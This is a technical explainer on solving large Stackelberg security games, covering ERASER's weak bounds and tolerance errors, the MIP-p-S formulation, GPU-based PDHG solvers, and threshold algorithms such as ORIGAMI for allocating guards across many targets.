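Simplex and interior-point methods can't handle the requirement that an unknown be exactly 0 or 1, so branch and bound begins by dropping it. This leaves a linear program called the relaxation. Its value is a bound, because the true optimum can't be better. If a binary unknown comes out as a fraction, the solver makes two copies of the program, one with that unknown fixed at 0 and the other at 1. It treats each copy in the same way, and discards any copy whose bound is no better than the best whole-number solution so far. The method works well when the bounds are close to the true values, because the solver can then discard most copies early.

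ERASER's bounds are usually far from the true values. The program requires the aₜ values to add up to 1, and the relaxation can satisfy this by spreading the attack evenly, with aₜ = 1/n at every target, instead of setting aₜ to 1 at a single target. With a million targets, the right-hand side (1 − aₜ) × Z, which should be 0 at the attacked target, then equals 0.999999 × Z at every target. Because Z is large, the constraints barely limit d, the defender's payoff in the program, and d need not match the defender's real payoff from an attack.

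In the three-target game, the defender's true optimum is −3.75 and no outcome is better than 0. With Z = 100, the relaxation gives the defender 64. It puts the guard permanently at target 1 and splits the attack across the three targets as (0.36, 0.30, 0.34). At target 2, for example, the defender's real payoff is −6, but the constraint adds 0.70 × 100, which raises it to 64.

The smallest safe constants, which Casorrán and colleagues worked out, are 10, 6 and 2 for the defender's rows in this game and 10 for each of the attacker's. They lower the bound from 64 to 0, but 0 is the payoff the defender would get if every attack failed, so the bound still gives no information about where the guard should stand.

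Branching improves the bound very slowly. If the solver fixes aₜ at 1, it gets the multiple-LP program for target t, which has an exact value. Fixing aₜ at 0 rules out only that target, and the attack spreads over the others. Even after the solver has ruled out 999,990 of a million targets, the last ten can each take a tenth of the attack, and the bound is still about 0.9 × Z. Ruling out half the targets at once doesn't help either, because the attack can spread over the other half million. In the worst case, the solver has to solve one linear program for every target, as in the multiple-LP method, and manage the search as well.

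Casorrán and colleagues measured the gap between ERASER's first bound and the true optimum on 300 random games with 10 to 70 targets and several types of attacker. The gap averaged 205 per cent, which means the bound from the relaxation was about three times the defender's best achievable payoff.

Binary unknowns and large constants don't always cause this trouble. Kiekintveld and colleagues also tested ORIGAMI-MILP, a program for games in which coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. It has n binary unknowns and the same kind of constant as ERASER, but it minimises v. The constraints that keep v at or above the attacker's payoff at each target contain no binary unknowns, so the relaxation doesn't weaken them. The first bound is therefore exact (3.75 in the three-target game). ORIGAMI-MILP took seconds on the largest games that ERASER solved, and the experiments with it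 went up to 40,000 targets.

### How an attack on no target can pass as valid

Worse, at a million targets, a solver may return a wrong answer to ERASER and label it optimal. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so solvers accept a binary unknown as 0 or 1 if it is close enough. The default tolerance is 10⁻⁵ in Gurobi (*Tolerances and User-Scaling*) and CPLEX (IBM's *integrality tolerance*), 5 × 10⁻⁶ in Xpress (FICO's *MIPTOL*), and 10⁻⁶ in HiGHS.

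With a million targets, spreading the attack evenly sets every aₜ to 10⁻⁶. These values add up to 1, so they satisfy the constraint that the attacker must choose a target. But each value is close enough to 0 to count as 0, so every aₜ also passes the check that it is binary. The solver can therefore accept a solution in which the attacker attacks nothing. The table gives the number of targets at which an even spread starts to fall within each default tolerance.

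| Solver | Default tolerance | Number of targets |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 |
| CPLEX | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 |
| Xpress | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 200,000 |
| HiGHS | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 |

In such a solution, the defender's payoff d can be close to Z. No genuine solution has a payoff near that, so if the solver finds the false one, it discards all the genuine ones as inferior. The false solution's coverage vector may be useless, because almost any coverage satisfies the constraints.

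This won't necessarily happen. Gurobi says its solver isn't designed to look for solutions that are valid only because of the tolerances. In a large game, the relaxation also has many optimal solutions. Some of them concentrate the attack on a few hundred targets, where the values of aₜ are too large for the solver to accept as 0. The 2009 experiments were too small for the problem to appear. With 3,000 targets, spreading the attack evenly sets each aₜ to 0.00033, more than 30 times the largest tolerance in the table.

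A related error can occur in a game of any size if Z is too large. Gurobi illustrates it with the constraint x ≤ 10⁶ × y, where y is binary and x should be 0 whenever y is 0. A value of y = 0.0000099999 counts as 0, yet it allows x to be 9.999. In ERASER, aₜ can be 0.99999 at the attacked target and still count as 1. If Z is a million, d can then exceed the defender's real payoff by 10, which is a serious error when payoffs range from −100 to 100, as in the 2009 experiments. For those payoffs, Z never needs to be more than 200, which limits the error to 0.002. Smaller constants don't prevent the even spread, though, because that solution still satisfies all the constraints.

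The obvious remedy is a stricter tolerance, but Gurobi says this often has limited success and recommends a separate setting, *IntegralityFocus*. Gurobi's tolerance setting, *IntFeasTol*, can go as low as 10⁻⁹, a value that an even spread would reach only at a billion targets, but Gurobi warns that very strict tolerances can make the solver much slower. IBM lets users set the tolerance in CPLEX to zero, though rounding can still leave small deviations.

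Checking for the error takes one pass through the targets. The coverage vector determines the attacker's payoff at each target, which is enough to find the attacker's best target and calculate the defender's payoff there. If that payoff differs from the solver's d, the solver's answer is wrong. The check only detects the error, so the defender still needs a better program or a different algorithm to get a correct answer.

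### Programs without large constants

Casorrán and colleagues avoid both the weak bounds and the false attacks with a program called MIP-p-S, which has no large constants. For one type of attacker, it is the combined linear program from the previous section, with a separate block of unknowns for each possible attack. For each pair of targets s and t, an unknown yₛₜ represents the probability that the attacker strikes s and a resource covers t. The constraints are:

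- each yₛₜ is between 0 and aₛ
- the sum of yₛₜ over all targets t is at most m × aₛ
- within the block for s, the attacker's payoff at s is at least as high as at any other target

If aₛ is greater than 0, dividing the block for s by aₛ gives an ordinary coverage vector under which s is one of the attacker's best choices. An attack spread over several targets is therefore a weighted average of valid solutions to the original problem, one for each target with a share of the attack. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the relaxation can't give the defender more than the true optimum.

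In the three-target game, a₃ has to be 0, and every mixture of the best solutions for targets 1 and 2 gives −3.75, the true optimum. Casorrán and colleagues proved that in every basic security game with one type of attacker, including this one, the linear constraints describe exactly the averages of the whole-number solutions. So the solver doesn't need binary unknowns, and rounding can't produce a solution in which no target is attacked.

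With several attacker types, binary unknowns are still necessary, because all the attackers face the same coverage. Casorrán and colleagues proved that in this case the bound from MIP-p-S is never worse than ERASER's. On the 300 random games where ERASER's gap averaged 205 per cent, the gap of MIP-p-S averaged 1.7 per cent.

A formulation with better bounds isn't always faster, because its linear programs are larger. ERASER was the fastest on about 80 per cent of the games with a narrow range of payoffs, though MIP-p-S was faster on the hardest of them. Casorrán and colleagues then ran 300 harder games, with 30 to 70 targets and 6 to 12 attacker types. Within the 30-minute limit, MIP-p-S solved 95 per cent of these games and ERASER solved 45 per cent.

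Bustamante and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different solver, SCIP. On games with 40 targets, 10 resources and 8 attacker types, MIP-p-S took 86 seconds and ERASER took 701. With 30 resources, ERASER was faster, at 28 seconds against 227. Their largest games had 75 targets and came from border patrol, where guards from neighbouring precincts have to work in pairs. MIP-p-S was fastest in all the border-patrol games. In those with a few very large payoffs, its average gap was 5 per cent, while ERASER's was 390 per cent.

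These games have far fewer than a million targets. At a million, MIP-p-S is far too big to load, even with one attacker type. The larger of the two programs in Gurobi's logs had about 66 million rows before the solver simplified it, a size MIP-p-S reaches at about 5,700 targets with one attacker type. Casorrán and colleagues identified the size of the linear programs as the main obstacle and suggested splitting them into parts or adding constraints only as needed.

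### An integer program for a network with 20,000 nodes

Integer programs can handle larger security problems if the attacker's choice doesn't need binary unknowns. *Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026) uses one such program to find the optimal network defences and compares language models' choices with them. It cites earlier work in which the program typically solved attack graphs with 20,000 nodes in less than four minutes.

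An attack graph maps the ways into a network. Its nodes are positions an intruder can reach, and each link is a step that succeeds with some probability. The defender spends a budget on security controls, such as firewalls or staff training, that make particular steps less likely to succeed. The intruder then takes the path with the best chance of reaching a given target node.

The chance of completing a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, which would make the problem a polynomial program. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so finding the intruder's best path becomes a linear program. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Replacing the intruder's program with its dual turns the maximisation into a minimisation, which fits inside the defender's own program. The only binary unknowns are the defender's decisions about whether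 to buy each control.

ERASER needs its binary unknowns to identify the attacked target. In the network problem, as in a zero-sum security game, the defender only wants to minimize the attacker's best result, so the program has to calculate the intruder's best chance but doesn't have to identify the path. The 20,000 nodes also aren't comparable with a number of targets, because each of these graphs has a single target and the other nodes are positions on the way to it.

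## Do newer solvers on graphics processors remove the limit?

Simplex and interior-point methods spend most of their time solving systems of equations. First-order methods avoid this by only multiplying the table of constraints by a list of numbers at each step, which suits a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. With these methods, the zero-sum linear program with a million targets is a fairly small problem, but they help much less with the other formulations.

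### One step of the primal-dual hybrid gradient method

Most of the new solvers build on the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which alternates between updating the primal variables and the dual variables. The primal variables are the program's unknowns, which here are the coverages cₜ and the attacker's payoff level v. The dual variables are multipliers, one per constraint. In a zero-sum security game, the multiplier yₜ on target t's constraint is the probability that the attacker strikes t. The multiplier p on the resource constraint is the amount by which one more guard would lower the attacker's payoff.

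Lu, Peng and Yang (2025) give the general update in *cuPDLPx*, a paper on a GPU solver of that name. Suppose the attacker gains uₜ from target t if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. With step sizes τ and σ, one step is then:

1. Add τ(uₜyₜ − p) to each cₜ, and cut the result off at 0 and 1.
2. Subtract τ(1 − y₁ − … − yₙ) from v.
3. Set c̄ₜ to twice the new cₜ minus the old one, and v̄ likewise.
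4. Add σ(uₜ(1 − c̄ₜ) − v̄) to each yₜ, and cut the result off at 0.
5. Add σ(c̄₁ + … + c̄ₙ − m) to p, and cut the result off at 0.

Coverage rises where an attack is both likely and damaging, and attacks become more likely where the attacker gains more than v. The penalty on using guards rises when the total coverage requires more guards than the defender has. Line 3 extrapolates slightly, because without this step the two lists can circle the solution without reaching it.

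The table shows the three-target game with one guard, starting from zero with both step sizes at 0.09.

| | Coverages | v | Attack probabilities | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| After step 1 | (0, 0, 0) | −0.09 | (0.92, 0.56, 0.20) | 0 |
| After step 2 | (0.82, 0.30, 0.04) | −0.03 | (0.33, 0.77, 0.36) | 0.12 |
| Solution | (0.625, 0.375, 0) | 3.75 | (0.375, 0.625, 0) | 3.75 |

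At the solution, 10 × 0.375 and 6 × 0.625 both equal the multiplier on total coverage, 3.75, so the coverages stop moving. After two steps, v is still far from 3.75 and the attack probabilities don't yet add up to 1. PDHG takes many steps that each need little computation, while an interior-point method takes a few dozen that each need much more.

According to lecture slides from CO@Work (2024), a summer school on optimisation, the step sizes τ and σ must satisfy τ × σ × ‖A‖² ≤ 1, where ‖A‖ measures how much the constraint table A can stretch a list of numbers. In the three-target game, ‖A‖ is about 10.1, so if the two step sizes are equal, each can be at most 0.099. With a million targets and values up to 10, ‖A‖ is about 1,000, because v appears in every target's row and every coverage appears in the resource row. Equal steps would then have to be about a hundred times shorter. Solvers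 reduce this problem by rescaling the rows and columns of A before they start.

Each step uses the table twice, in lines 1 and 2 and again in lines 4 and 5, and takes fewer than 20 arithmetic operations per target, or under 20 million for a million targets. Moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. *D-PDLP* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which spreads PDHG over several GPUs, estimates the time per step from the amount of data the chip must move. For a million targets, that is roughly 150 megabytes per step. *Concurrent Crossover for PDHG* (Rothberg, 2025) lists peak memory speeds of 4 terabytes a second for a recent GPU and 205 gigabytes a second for a 16-core server. At those speeds, a step would take about 40 microseconds on the GPU and 0.7 milliseconds on the server. A million steps would take less than a minute on the GPU and about 12 minutes on the server.

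### The largest programs solved so far

Google's PDLP turned PDHG into a practical solver by adding rescaling, restarts and other refinements. One of its GPU successors is cuPDLPx, whose main rival is HPR-LP, from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. Chen, Lai and colleagues explain in *Recent Developments in HPR Methods for Large-Scale Linear Programming* (2026) that the two solvers' basic steps are identical when their settings match, though their restarts and rescaling differ. It is unclear which solver is faster. Lu and colleagues found that cuPDLPx was faster overall, while *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025) reports the best overall performance for HPR-LP.

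Lu and colleagues tested cuPDLPx on 383 linear programs from a standard library, using one NVIDIA H100 GPU. The million-target zero-sum program has 3 million nonzero entries, the same range as the 94 programs they class as medium-sized. Version 0.4.0 solved all 94 to a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, in an average of 2.6 seconds. At 10⁻⁸ it solved 93, in an average of 7.1 seconds. (Both are shifted geometric means, which give less weight to a few very slow cases.)

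GPUs can also solve much larger programs. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck, 2026) describes a method that splits both the program and its solution across many GPUs. The table compares some of the paper's test problems with the zero-sum security game. The times exclude loading the data.

| Problem | Unknowns | Rows | Nonzero entries | GPUs | Time |
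|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods shipped through warehouses to stores | 13.6 billion | 2.0 million | 40.8 billion | 76, mixed | 32 minutes |
| Bound on the shortest tour of 100 million stars | 1.2 billion | 163 million | 6.3 billion | 8 H200 | 10 minutes |
| Matching groups in a statistical study | 40 million | 22 million | 2.8 billion | 2 H200 | 4 minutes |
| Locating heat sources, easy version | 32 million | 16 million | 125 million | 8 Quadro RTX 6000 | 8 hours |
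| Locating heat sources, hard version | 32 million | 16 million | 125 million | – | not solved |
| Zero-sum security game, a million targets | 1 million | 1 million | 3 million | – | not tested |

In an earlier Google study, the star problem took 21 hours on ordinary processors, and Gurobi took 32 hours on the matching problem. The accuracy standards in the table differ, however. For the star and matching results, the solver only had to bring the objective to within about 1 per cent of its bound, while solutions to the shipping problem and the easy heat-source problem had to pass nine checks to a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

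Size alone predicts solving time poorly. The two heat-source problems have the same dimensions, but one took 935,040 steps and the other remained unsolved.

No published work appears to test these solvers on a security game. The nearest experiment, in *Black-Box Followers, White-Box Leaders* (2026), used random security games with 2 to 300 targets. Its method estimates the attacker's reaction from trial changes to the defence and does not solve a linear program.

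Even if the million-target game needed as many steps as the easy heat-source problem, it would finish in minutes. The program may also shrink before the first step, because HPR-LP merges rows and columns that play the same part in it, which Chen and colleagues call folding. If the million targets had only 50 different values, the solver could work with 50 coverage variables and v.

A defender can try this without research code. Gurobi added PDHG in version 13.0 and has fully supported the GPU version since 13.0.2. NVIDIA's *Convex Optimization Features*, the documentation for its cuOpt solver, describes a default mode that runs PDLP and an interior-point method on the GPU and simplex on the CPU, then returns whichever answer comes first. HiGHS includes cuPDLP-C, a GPU version of PDLP from Lu's group and Cardinal Operations, whose commercial solver COPT can also run PDLP on a GPU.

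### Formulations that remain too hard

A GPU can calculate ERASER's weak bounds faster, but it can't make them tighter. Branch and bound also relies on restarting simplex from a corner, and PDHG doesn't normally stop at a corner. According to NVIDIA's *Decision Optimization*, cuOpt's support for integer programs is still in beta and focuses on finding good solutions quickly. Those solutions may be enough for some defenders, but finding them doesn't prove they are optimal.

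The multiple-LP method still requires solving a million linear programs, which would take one GPU 30 days at 2.6 seconds each. More GPUs would shorten that, so the obstacle is mainly cost. Starting each program from the solution to a similar one, which cuOpt allows, might reduce the cost.

At a million targets, combining the programs into one, as Casorrán and colleagues did, produces about 150 times as many nonzero entries as the shipping problem has. The combined program would have as many nonzero entries as the shipping problem at about 82,000 targets, but as many rows as the star problem at only about 9,000. The practical limit probably lies between those two sizes, well above what older solvers could manage and well below a million.

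Listing every assignment becomes infeasible at much smaller sizes. With only 100 targets and 10 resources, there are over 1,200 times as many assignments as there are unknowns in the shipping problem. The compact form avoids this list, but it cannot always do so when a resource covers several targets together. Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games*, note that the air-marshal and airport-screening problems are NP-hard. They accepted solutions about 5 per cent worse in exchange for speed-ups of up to 1,000 times.

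Linear programming cannot express the polynomial constraints that arise in patrolling. cuOpt accepts quadratic constraints only if they are convex, which rules out an equation that contains the product of two free probabilities. It also uses its interior-point method instead of PDLP for any problem with quadratic constraints. Gurobi 13.0 has a new method for nonlinear programs that can handle such products, but it guarantees only a local optimum unless the problem is convex.

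### Low accuracy and exact ties

Most PDHG solvers stop early because computing the last digits of a solution takes so long. HiGHS's *GPU acceleration* page warns that HiGHS itself may reject a solution that PDLP reports as optimal. Rothberg (2026) measured the trade-off between speed and accuracy in *Hybridizing PDHG and Interior-Point Methods*, using 43 public linear programs of modest size. PDHG ran on a GPU and the interior-point method ran on the main processor of the same machine. The last column gives the largest error in each solution, averaged over the programs.

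| Method | Relative time | Average largest error |
|---|---|---|
| PDHG, tolerance 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| PDHG, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | 2.29 | 0.0003 |
| PDHG, tolerance 10⁻⁸ | 3.56 | 0.00001 |
| Interior point | 1.16 | 0.00000001 |

The interior-point method was almost as fast as the loosest PDHG setting and millions of times more accurate. An interior-point method that handles the column for v separately can solve a zero-sum game with a million targets, so a GPU may not be worth using for such a game.

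The errors exceed the tolerances because the stopping tests are relative. cuPDLPx takes the square root of the sum of the squared violations across all rows and compares it with the tolerance times the combined size of the constraint limits. In the earlier zero-sum example with a million targets and 10,000 guards, a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ allows a combined violation of 1.15. If all of it fell on one target, the attacker could gain about 9.8 there instead of the optimal 8.62. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the largest possible error is about 0.0001. The defender can check a solution by calculating the attacker's payoff at every target. In a zero-sum game, the highest payoff is exactly what the defender stands to lose.

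When the game isn't zero-sum, a tiny error in the coverage can greatly increase the defender's loss. Suppose the attacker's values in the three-target game stay the same, but the defender loses 1 from a successful attack on target 1 and 20 from one on target 2. The best coverage is still (0.625, 0.375, 0). The attacker is indifferent between targets 1 and 2 and by convention chooses target 1, so the defender's expected loss is 0.375. Now suppose the solver returns (0.6251, 0.3749, 0), an error of 0.0001 on each of the first two targets. The attacker expects 3.749 from target 1 and 3.7506 from target 2, so he attacks target 2, and the defender's expected loss rises to 12.5.

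A large game can have more than a hundred thousand targets tied in this way, and any error will break most of the ties. The attack probabilities identify the attack set more reliably than the payoffs do, because the cut-off in line 4 sets some of them to exactly zero. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, with fixed step sizes, the pattern of cut-offs eventually becomes exactly right. The proof assumes that every inequality constraint that holds with equality at the solution has a nonzero dual variable. It gives no bound on the number of steps, so a solver that stops at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ may stop too soon.

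Crossover can restore the ties almost exactly, but it can be slow. Deliberately breaking the tie is faster. In the example, lowering target 1's coverage from 0.6251 to 0.6249 raises the attacker's payoff there to 3.751, just above the 3.7506 at target 2. The attacker returns to target 1, and the defender's expected loss falls to 0.3751.

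## When can a static game be solved without a solver?

In the zero-sum linear program, only the attacker's payoff level v and the limit on the number of guards link the targets. For a fixed v, each target's constraint has one unknown, the target's own coverage, which takes one line of arithmetic to compute. A laptop can then find the right v for a million targets in under a second.

### One threshold and n small problems

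Suppose again that the attacker gains Uₜ from target t if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. With coverage cₜ, an attack there is worth (1 − cₜ) × Uₜ on average. The defender wants to push this down to some level q, the threshold, at every target. A target worth q or less needs no guard. At any other target, the cheapest coverage that works is the one that makes (1 − cₜ) × Uₜ equal to q. Both cases fit in one formula:

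cₜ = max(0, 1 − q/Uₜ)

No other target appears in it, so a threshold splits the game into n separate problems of one line each.

Adding up the coverages gives the number of guards that a threshold requires. A lower threshold always requires more guards, so the defender can find the true threshold by binary search. If a guess requires more guards than the defender has, the true threshold is higher, and if it requires fewer, the true threshold is lower. In the game with values 10, 6 and 2 and one guard, the search starts at 5, halfway between 0 and 10.

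| Threshold tried | Coverages | Guards required | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.5, 0.167, 0) | 0.667 | go lower |
| 2.5 | (0.75, 0.583, 0) | 1.333 | go higher |
| 3.75 | (0.625, 0.375, 0) | 1 | stop |

Halving rarely hits the exact answer so soon, but 34 guesses always narrow a range of 10 to less than a billionth. For the earlier game with a million targets and 10,000 guards, that means evaluating the formula 34 million times. Simplex needs at least 138,000 pivots on the same game, and each pivot that lowers v changes a million slacks. The search can also be split among, say, a hundred servers, with each adding up the coverages of its own targets and sending back one number per guess.

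The defender can also calculate the threshold exactly. Lerma, Kreinovich and Kiekintveld (2011), in *Linear-Time Resource Allocation in Security Games with Identical Fully Protective Resources*, sort the targets from the most to the least valuable and suppose that the first k of them receive some coverage. (Here k counts covered targets, not patrollers.) Their coverages add up to k minus q times the sum of 1/U over those targets. Setting this total equal to m, the number of guards, gives

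q = (k − m) / (1/U₁ + 1/U₂ + … + 1/Uₖ)

The right k is the one for which q lies between the value of the last covered target and the value of the next one down. In the three-target game there are only three possibilities:

- For k = 1, q = (1 − 1) / 0.1 = 0. This is below 6, so target 2 would be far more attractive than target 1, and k is too small.
- For k = 2, q = (2 − 1) / (0.1 + 0.167) = 3.75. This lies between 6 and 2, so k is right.
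- For k = 3, q = (3 − 1) / (0.1 + 0.167 + 0.5) = 2.61. This is above 2, so the formula would give target 3 a coverage of −0.30, and k is too large.

The coverages are then 1 − 3.75/10 = 0.625 and 1 − 3.75/6 = 0.375, matching the linear program's solution. If the defender hires a second guard, the correct k is 3, the threshold drops to 1.30, and the coverages rise to (0.870, 0.783, 0.348).

### Games that are not zero-sum

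The threshold does not depend on the defender's payoffs, but these often don't change the solution. Kiekintveld and colleagues proved that the same coverage vector is a strong Stackelberg solution if, at every target, coverage makes an attack strictly better for the defender and strictly worse for the attacker. The resources must also be identical, each must be free to cover any one target, and the attacker must strike only once.

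The proof shows that the defender can't do better by shifting coverage. Suppose targets 1 and 2 are tied at the threshold, and the defender moves more coverage to target 1. Targets outside the attack set have no coverage to take, so the extra guard time must come from target 2. This raises the attacker's payoff at target 2 above the threshold, and the attacker strikes there, where the defender now has less coverage than before. The attack set should also be as large as possible, because the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour and a wider choice of targets can't hurt the defender.

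This is why the optimal coverage in the previous section stayed at (0.625, 0.375, 0) when the defender's losses changed to 1 and 20. The defender's payoffs determine only which of the tied targets the attacker picks, and one pass through the attack set finds that target. The covered targets tie to within rounding error because their coverage is all computed from the same q.

The conditions rule out some games, such as those where the attacker wants a confrontation with guards and so gains from coverage. In those games, the defender would have to go back to ERASER or the multiple-LP method.

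A guarded target doesn't have to be worth nothing to the attacker. In general, the coverage that brings a target down to the threshold is

cₜ = (attacker's payoff if uncovered − q) / (attacker's payoff if uncovered − attacker's payoff if covered)

with the result cut off at 0 and 1.

The upper cut-off creates a complication, because a target can now have a guard every day and still be the attacker's favourite. Suppose a defender with two guards protects three targets:

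| Target | Attacker's gain, unguarded | Attacker's gain, guarded | Defender's loss, unguarded | Defender's loss, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A permanent guard at A limits the attacker's payoff there to 5, and the defender cannot reduce it further. If the second guard is always at B, the attacker strikes A and the defender loses 8. If the second guard is at B only one day in six, the attacker also expects 5 from B and chooses B, by the usual convention that ties are broken in the defender's favor. The defender's expected loss falls to 2.5, so the defender does better by leaving the second guard idle most of the time.

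Lerma and colleagues therefore add a final step to their algorithm for the general case. If some target has full coverage, the algorithm finds the highest payoff the attacker can get from such a target. It then lowers the coverage of any other target that the defender would rather see attacked, until that target offers the attacker the same payoff. This step takes two more passes through the targets.

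### ORIGAMI and its faster successors

The first algorithm to exploit this structure was ORIGAMI (Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference), which Kiekintveld and colleagues published alongside ERASER. Instead of guessing the threshold, it starts at the top and works down:

1. Sort the targets by the attacker's payoff if they are uncovered, and start with only the highest in the attack set.
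2. Work out how much extra coverage would bring every target in the attack set down to the uncovered payoff of the next target on the list.
3. If the defender has enough coverage left, assign it, add the next target to the attack set and repeat from step 2.

ORIGAMI can stop for two reasons. If the remaining coverage isn't enough to bring the next target into the attack set, ORIGAMI divides it among the targets already there, in the proportions that keep them tied. If a target reaches a coverage of 1, the attacker's payoff there can't fall any further, so ORIGAMI takes that payoff as the final level and sets the other coverages to match. This second rule directly gives the idle guard in the example with targets A, B and C.

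In the three-target game with one guard, ORIGAMI first assigns 0.4 of the guard to target 1, lowering the attacker's expected payoff there from 10 to 6. Lowering the payoffs at targets 1 and 2 to 2 would take another 0.4 at target 1 and 0.667 at target 2, a total of 1.067, but only 0.6 of the guard is left. ORIGAMI divides this 0.6 in the ratio of 1/10 to 1/6, adding 0.225 to target 1 and 0.375 to target 2, so the final coverage vector is (0.625, 0.375, 0). ORIGAMI takes the same two steps as simplex but doesn't solve any systems of equations.

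Step 2 scales poorly because it revisits every target in the attack set each time the set grows. If the set grows to include all n targets, this adds up to about n²/2 updates, or 5 × 10¹¹ for a million targets.

To test the limit, Kiekintveld and colleagues ran ORIGAMI once on a game with 1,000,000 targets and 10,000 resources. It took 1.51 hours, only about seven times as long as ERASER took with 3,000 targets and 25 resources on the same machine. One run isn't enough to tell how much the time varies from game to game, but it does show that a game with a million targets could be solved in 2009 on a computer with 2 gigabytes of memory. Most of that time was probably avoidable. According to a footnote in the paper, a binary search for the size of the attack set would be faster, though slightly more complicated to program.

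Lerma and colleagues worked out such a search two years later. Their general algorithm sorts all 2n of the attacker's payoffs, covered and uncovered, into one list. Assuming that q lies between two neighbouring payoffs determines which targets have full, partial or no coverage, and a single linear equation then gives q. If the result falls above or below that interval, the search moves in that direction. With a million targets, about 21 rounds of halving find the right interval, and each round needs one pass through the targets. The total running time is proportional to n log n, as it is for sorting.

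They also found a way to avoid sorting when a guarded target is worth nothing to the attacker and no target has full coverage. The algorithm keeps a list of undecided targets, finds their median value, and calculates q as if every target at or above the median were covered and every undecided target below it were not. There are three possible results:

- If q is higher than the smallest value in the upper half, too many targets are covered. The lower half definitely gets no coverage, and the algorithm discards it.
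- If q is lower than the largest value in the lower half, too few targets are covered. The upper half definitely gets coverage, so the algorithm records its sum of 1/U and goes on with the lower half.
- If q lies between those two values, it is the answer.

Suppose we add two targets worth 1 each to the three-target game. The median of 10, 6, 2, 1 and 1 is 2. Covering the top three gives q = 2.61, which is above 2, so the two targets worth 1 drop out. The median of the remaining three is 6, and covering the top two gives q = 3.75, which lies between 6 and 2. Each round takes time proportional to the number of undecided targets, which halves every round, so the total time is proportional to n + n/2 + n/4 and so on, which never exceeds 2n.

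No algorithm can do fundamentally better, since any algorithm must read all n values. Lerma and colleagues report no run times, but the gap between their two methods can't matter much in practice, because a modern computer sorts a million numbers in a fraction of a second. The important improvement was from n² to n log n, which reduces about a trillion steps to tens of millions when n is a million.

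### Two kinds of resource

The results so far assume that all resources are identical. Defenders often have several kinds, such as guards and cameras, that work better in some places than in others. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012) studied this case in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*. In their model, the defender chooses how much of each resource to invest in each site instead of choosing probabilities. An attack on an undefended site does a certain amount of damage, and each unit of a resource invested there reduces the damage by an amount that depends on both the resource and the site.

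With one kind of resource, the solution is again to give each site just enough to bring its damage down to a common threshold. With two kinds, the defender also needs the exchange rate between them. Linear programming duality implies that a site should get only the first kind if that kind's effectiveness there, relative to the second, is above the exchange rate, and only the second kind if it is below. Golany and colleagues proved that, with r kinds of resource, some optimal allocation gives more than one kind to at most r − 1 sites, so with two kinds, at most one site needs both. Once the defender knows the threshold and the exchange rate, the allocation for every other site is again a one-line calculation.

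With a single kind of resource, a bigger budget never reduces any site's allocation, as the second guard in the three-target game showed, but with two kinds it can. In an example from Golany and colleagues, the damage to an undefended site is 2 at site 1 and 1 at site 2. A unit of resource A reduces the damage by 1 at site 1 and by 0.6 at site 2. A unit of resource B reduces it by 0.8 at site 1 and by 0.2 at site 2.

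| Available | Site 1 gets | Site 2 gets | Damage at the worst site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of A | 1 A | nothing | 1.00 |
| 1 unit of A and 2 of B, with A fixed at site 1 | 1 A and 0.4 B | 1.6 B | 0.68 |
| 1 unit of A and 2 of B, free choice | 2 B | 1 A | 0.40 |

When the two units of B arrive, the best plan moves A to the other site. A defender who cannot move A from site 1 can do no better than 0.68. Golany and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee, that if the supply of only one kind grows, there is always an optimal plan in which no site gets less of that kind than before.

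*A two-resource allocation algorithm* (2017) presents a fast method for allocating two resources that was more efficient in practice than either general linear programming solvers or a specialised method from the mid-1980s. The comparison predates the GPU solvers described in the previous section, so it doesn't show how the method would perform against them.

The older method is probably the one in *A Two-Resource Allocation Problem Solvable in Linear Time*, which divides two resources among n tasks so that the slowest task finishes as early as possible. This scheduling problem is mathematically the same, with completion times in place of damage. If so, the older method ran slower in practice than the newer one despite its linear-time guarantee, presumably because each of its steps takes longer.

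### Attackers who strike several targets

An attacker with several teams can strike more than one target at once, so the number of possible attacks grows in the same way as the number of defensive assignments. With three strikes and a million targets, there are 1.7 × 10¹⁷ combinations. If the game is additive, meaning that each side's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs at the attacked targets, the attacker's strategy still reduces to a list of n attack probabilities, just as the defender's reduces to a coverage vector.

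But the threshold needs an adjustment. Suppose the attacker in the three-target game makes two strikes and the defender has one guard. The table compares the old coverage with the best coverage.

| Target | Value | Old coverage | Expected gain | Best coverage | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.625 | 3.75 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.375 | 3.75 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.0 |
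| **Attacker's best two** | | | **7.50** | | **6.80** |

The defender now wants to minimise the sum of the two largest gains instead of the largest one. Because target 1 is worth more, a given amount of guard time reduces the attacker's gain more there, so the defender moves coverage to target 1 until it is no more attractive than target 3. The attacker always strikes target 2 and divides the other strike between targets 1 and 3.

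Emadi and Bhattacharya (2020) proved in *On the Characterization of Saddle Point Equilibrium for Security Games* that the general solution is similar. In a zero-sum additive game where guards give full protection, the partly covered targets all share one level, with at most one exception, such as target 2 in the example. Because so few patterns are possible, their algorithm finds the right one in linear time if the targets are already sorted by value. Sorting them first adds n log n time. Their previous algorithm took time proportional to n².

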